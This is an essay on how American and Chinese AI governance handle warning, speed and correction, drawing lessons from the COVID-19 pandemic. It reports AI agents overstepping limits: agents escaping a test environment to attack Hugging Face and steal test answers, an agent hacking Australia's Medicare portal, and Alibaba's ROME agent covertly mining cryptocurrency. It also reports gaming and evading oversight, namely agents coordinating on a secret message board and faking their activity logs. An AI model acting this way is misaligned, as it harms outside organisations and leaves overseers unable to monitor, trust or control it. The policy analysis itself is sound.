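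The United States and China also respond to each other. A simple cross-country regression treats each country's result as independent of the others, which was only roughly true of the pandemic and would be much less true of AI. If the United States relaxed its safety rules because it feared losing to China, part of the resulting danger would come from the rivalry rather than from either political system.

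Most other countries have no frontier AI companies, so an AI emergency would probably reach them from abroad, as the virus did. Pandemic averages are more useful for predicting how their governments would respond, especially whether officials could carry out emergency measures and whether the governments would report the damage honestly.

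## Warning, speed and correction in American and Chinese AI governance

During the pandemic, governments differed in how early they warned others, how quickly they acted and how well they corrected mistakes. The United States and China face the same tests with AI, and by late 2026 both were rewriting their rules. Much of the urgency came from AI agents, programs that pursue a goal by acting on a computer with little supervision. That summer, several agents broke into other organisations' systems.

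### Who has to report an incident

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so its clearest reporting duties come from two states. California's SB 53 gives the developer of a frontier model 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the threat is imminent, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Members of the public can also file reports. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that each report must state whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a model.

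A short reporting deadline is of little use if the law does not cover the incident. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. A state official told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. SB 53 covers a short list of incidents outside evaluations, such as deaths, injuries and dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model.

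OpenAI could not have given an early warning anyway. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after others had contained it. The attack lasted about two and a half days, so even New York's deadline would have been too long to help Hugging Face, though a report could still have alerted other possible targets.

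The public may never see the reports that companies do file. California exempts them from public records requests, and the copies it sends to legislators and the governor may omit details that companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but a warning that stays inside government does not help people outside it protect themselves, as people in Wuhan found in January 2020.

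The federal position is less clear. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) says that on 9 October the White House made incident reporting mandatory for all AI companies, after an Anthropic model had accessed government networks without permission. AiSeek is an automated news site, and its story mentions no penalties for companies that fail to report. In mid-November California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was still accusing the federal government of leaving AI regulation to the companies.

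China's deadlines are much shorter on paper. Under general cybersecurity rules in force since November 2025, most network operators have four hours to report a serious incident to the authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. The rules mainly concern attacks on an operator's own systems, and it is less clear whether they would require a company to report an attack by its own AI agent on someone else.

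China's hospitals also had a system for reporting diseases within hours, but Wuhan's hospitals did not use it for the first cases of the new virus. The pandemic therefore strongly supports the view that a short deadline will not produce early warnings if the people who must report expect reporting to hurt them. This applies both to American companies worried about lawsuits and to Chinese companies worried about officials.

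### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, so it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that show the delays.

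| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it (by 12 August) | up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia (10 September) | at least 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office learning of the breach | 9 days |

If New York's 72-hour deadline had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 15 August, 26 days before it did. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 27 August. No reporting deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, because their length depended on how closely OpenAI monitored its own agents. It found the breach only by reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs.

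The Australian government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for about 36 hours. Staff then spent several days confirming the problem. This delay is less serious than the silence in Wuhan because nobody seems to have been hiding anything. But it shows that a free country can also be slow to pass on a warning.

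The public learned about these delays unusually quickly. A senator asked for the correspondence, and a minister released almost 100 pages of it on 23 November, about five months after the breach. By contrast, much of what outsiders know about Beijing's deliberations in January 2020 comes from leaked documents.

Australia plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct effects of the breach were minor but called it "completely unacceptable".

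The pandemic is only weak evidence that companies in democracies will report such breaches promptly. South Africa reported the Omicron variant quickly because independent scientists had found it and could say so. In the Medicare case, only people at the company responsible knew about the breach.

### What silence from China can mean

Chinese developers have also had trouble with agents. Researchers at Alibaba reported in a technical paper that an agent called ROME had opened a hidden connection to an outside server during training and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do either. Chinese companies therefore do not hide every failure. But there seems to be no publicly known attack by a Chinese company's agent comparable to those on Hugging Face and the Medicare portal.

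There are several possible reasons. Chinese companies may run fewer agents in dangerous tests, contain them better or have weaker models. They may also have missed some attacks, or reported them only to the authorities.

The lack of reported Chinese incidents is better evidence against attacks on foreign systems than against failures inside Chinese laboratories. A foreign company can report an attack on its own computers whatever China's government wants, and it was Hugging Face that told OpenAI about the July attack. If many Chinese AI agents were breaking into foreign systems, some victims would probably have said so, provided they could trace the attacker. A failure inside a laboratory, however, may have no outside witnesses.

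The American record is also incomplete. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of refusing to give details of them all. Counting published incidents would still make American AI look far more dangerous than Chinese AI, just as broad counting made Belgium's COVID-19 toll look worse than those of countries that hid deaths.

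Many autocracies heavily undercounted deaths during the pandemic, which is a strong reason to consider a lack of reported AI incidents in China poor evidence of safety. But it does not follow that China must be concealing serious incidents.

### Approval before release

China has much more formal control over which AI products reach the public than the United States does. Caixin Global describes a system in which companies register their algorithms with the state, undergo mandatory safety assessments and get approval before release. As of August 2026, American federal policy deliberately avoided such requirements and relied on developers to cooperate voluntarily on cybersecurity.

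Chinese approval might not have prevented either of OpenAI's attacks. Both involved experimental agents inside the company, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt systems that a developer does not offer to the public. American states have begun to regulate internal use. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, according to Sidley, a law firm.

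China's newest guidance also covers research and development. National Technical Committee 260, the state standards body for cybersecurity, drew up the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the internet regulator's guidance. The framework includes advice for model developers and an appendix on managing agents. It consists of principles and recommendations, so its effect will depend on what regulators enforce. According to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), stricter enforcement this year has come mainly from rules on labelling AI-generated content and rules for particular industries.

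California chose a lighter approach because legislators did not know enough to set detailed standards. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls this an evidence dilemma: acting too soon may entrench bad rules, while waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. This approach is sensible if early failures are small, but poor if the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

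During the pandemic, requiring approval before release helped when the regulator demanded good evidence and could judge it quickly. Democracies and autocracies can each have such a regulator or lack one, so the pandemic does not support the idea that approval before release is an autocratic strength. America's FDA waited for results from large vaccine trials, while Russia approved Sputnik V before its large trial had begun. But the FDA's control over coronavirus tests delayed testing in the United States by several weeks.

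### The case for rapid intervention

If AI could become dangerous within a year or two, a government that needs several years to pass a law may act too late. China's leaders could order a company to stop training a model without waiting for a legislature or fearing that a court would overrule them. On this argument, a state that can intervene at once has a greater advantage when there is less time to act.

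California's recent history supports the first part of the argument. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required AI companies to have annual outside audits and a way to shut their models down. The state passed the weaker SB 53 a year later. In November 2026, after the attacks, officials proposed letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors, and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The shutdown power was still only a recommendation more than two years after the veto.

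The second part of the argument is weaker, because the power to stop a company helps only if the government is willing to use it. Framework 3.0 warns that self-improving AI may develop faster than people can predict or control, but it also makes promoting AI innovation and development the first priority. Leaders who believe their country's power depends on AI could use the same authority to speed up a dangerous project and silence engineers who object.

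A government also needs to know when to intervene. China locked down Wuhan quickly once its leaders decided to, but only after officials had suppressed warnings for weeks. Across all countries, autocracies were not reliably quicker to impose restrictions. The pandemic is therefore weak evidence that an autocracy would intervene in AI sooner, and no evidence that it would choose the right moment.

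Democracies can also prepare emergency powers in advance. Chatham House recommends powers that take effect automatically under preset conditions and let officials demand data quickly and temporarily restrict what companies do, subject to judicial limits and strict transparency. During New Zealand's lockdown, the government confined almost everyone, and judges later ruled on whether it had acted lawfully. This is fairly strong evidence that quick coercion can coexist with legal limits, but not that officials would understand an AI system well enough to know what to shut down.

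Even emergency powers may be too slow to stop a fast attack by an AI agent. Someone at the company that developed the agent has to notice that it is misbehaving and be able to stop it. Rules that require developers to monitor their agents and test shutdown procedures may therefore matter more than how quickly a head of government can sign an order.

### Exposing false assurances

Outsiders check American companies in several ways. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack and found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a secret message board and about 700 had joined in. Some had faked parts of their activity logs. But OpenAI limited the investigation to 18 days of activity, even though it had detected irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

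Other critics do not need a company's permission. In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including some on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website, an incident the company had not disclosed. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled the public about its safeguards. A court could force the company to hand over documents it has withheld.

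Insiders have less protection than this suggests. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law's definition of catastrophic risk starts at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. This part of the law might therefore not protect an employee who reports a smaller failure, even one that could warn of a larger one. Outside evaluators also get no protection from retaliation.

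China's regulators can examine companies too, and mandatory assessments may give them information that American officials have to request or sue for. False assurances are harder to correct when they come from the state itself, because Chinese journalists and courts cannot openly challenge the national leadership. The police punished Li Wenliang just for warning colleagues about a disease. The pandemic strongly supports the view that weak limits on rulers make official claims less reliable. But the studies of death counts examined governments, so the pandemic is only weak evidence that American companies will be more honest than Chinese ones.

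### Reversing a bad policy

In 2024 eight members of Congress from California called the dangers that SB 1047 was meant to address "hypothetical". After the 2026 attacks, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The bill's author and other critics could say publicly that the veto had been a mistake. But Newsom changed course only after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Two of the eight members of Congress said they did not regret opposing the bill.

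China can also change its technical guidance quickly. Its standards committee published versions of the safety framework in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and the latest openly discusses agents and self-improving AI. Such revisions are easiest when they do not embarrass the leadership. If Xi had personally committed himself to a dangerous AI policy, officials might hesitate to criticise it, as they did with zero-COVID until late 2022. This inference is only moderately strong because it rests largely on one policy, and two democracies, New Zealand and Taiwan, were also late to prepare for a change in their COVID policies.

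The United States may also have become worse at correcting itself since the pandemic. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* no longer classes it as a liberal democracy, only as an electoral one, meaning that its elections are free enough for voters to remove their rulers but the legal limits on those rulers are weaker than in a liberal democracy. Those limits include the courts and legislatures that would have to stop a president from pursuing a reckless AI policy or hiding its results. Any advantage America's institutions gave it in 2020 is therefore weak evidence about how they would work in an AI emergency now.
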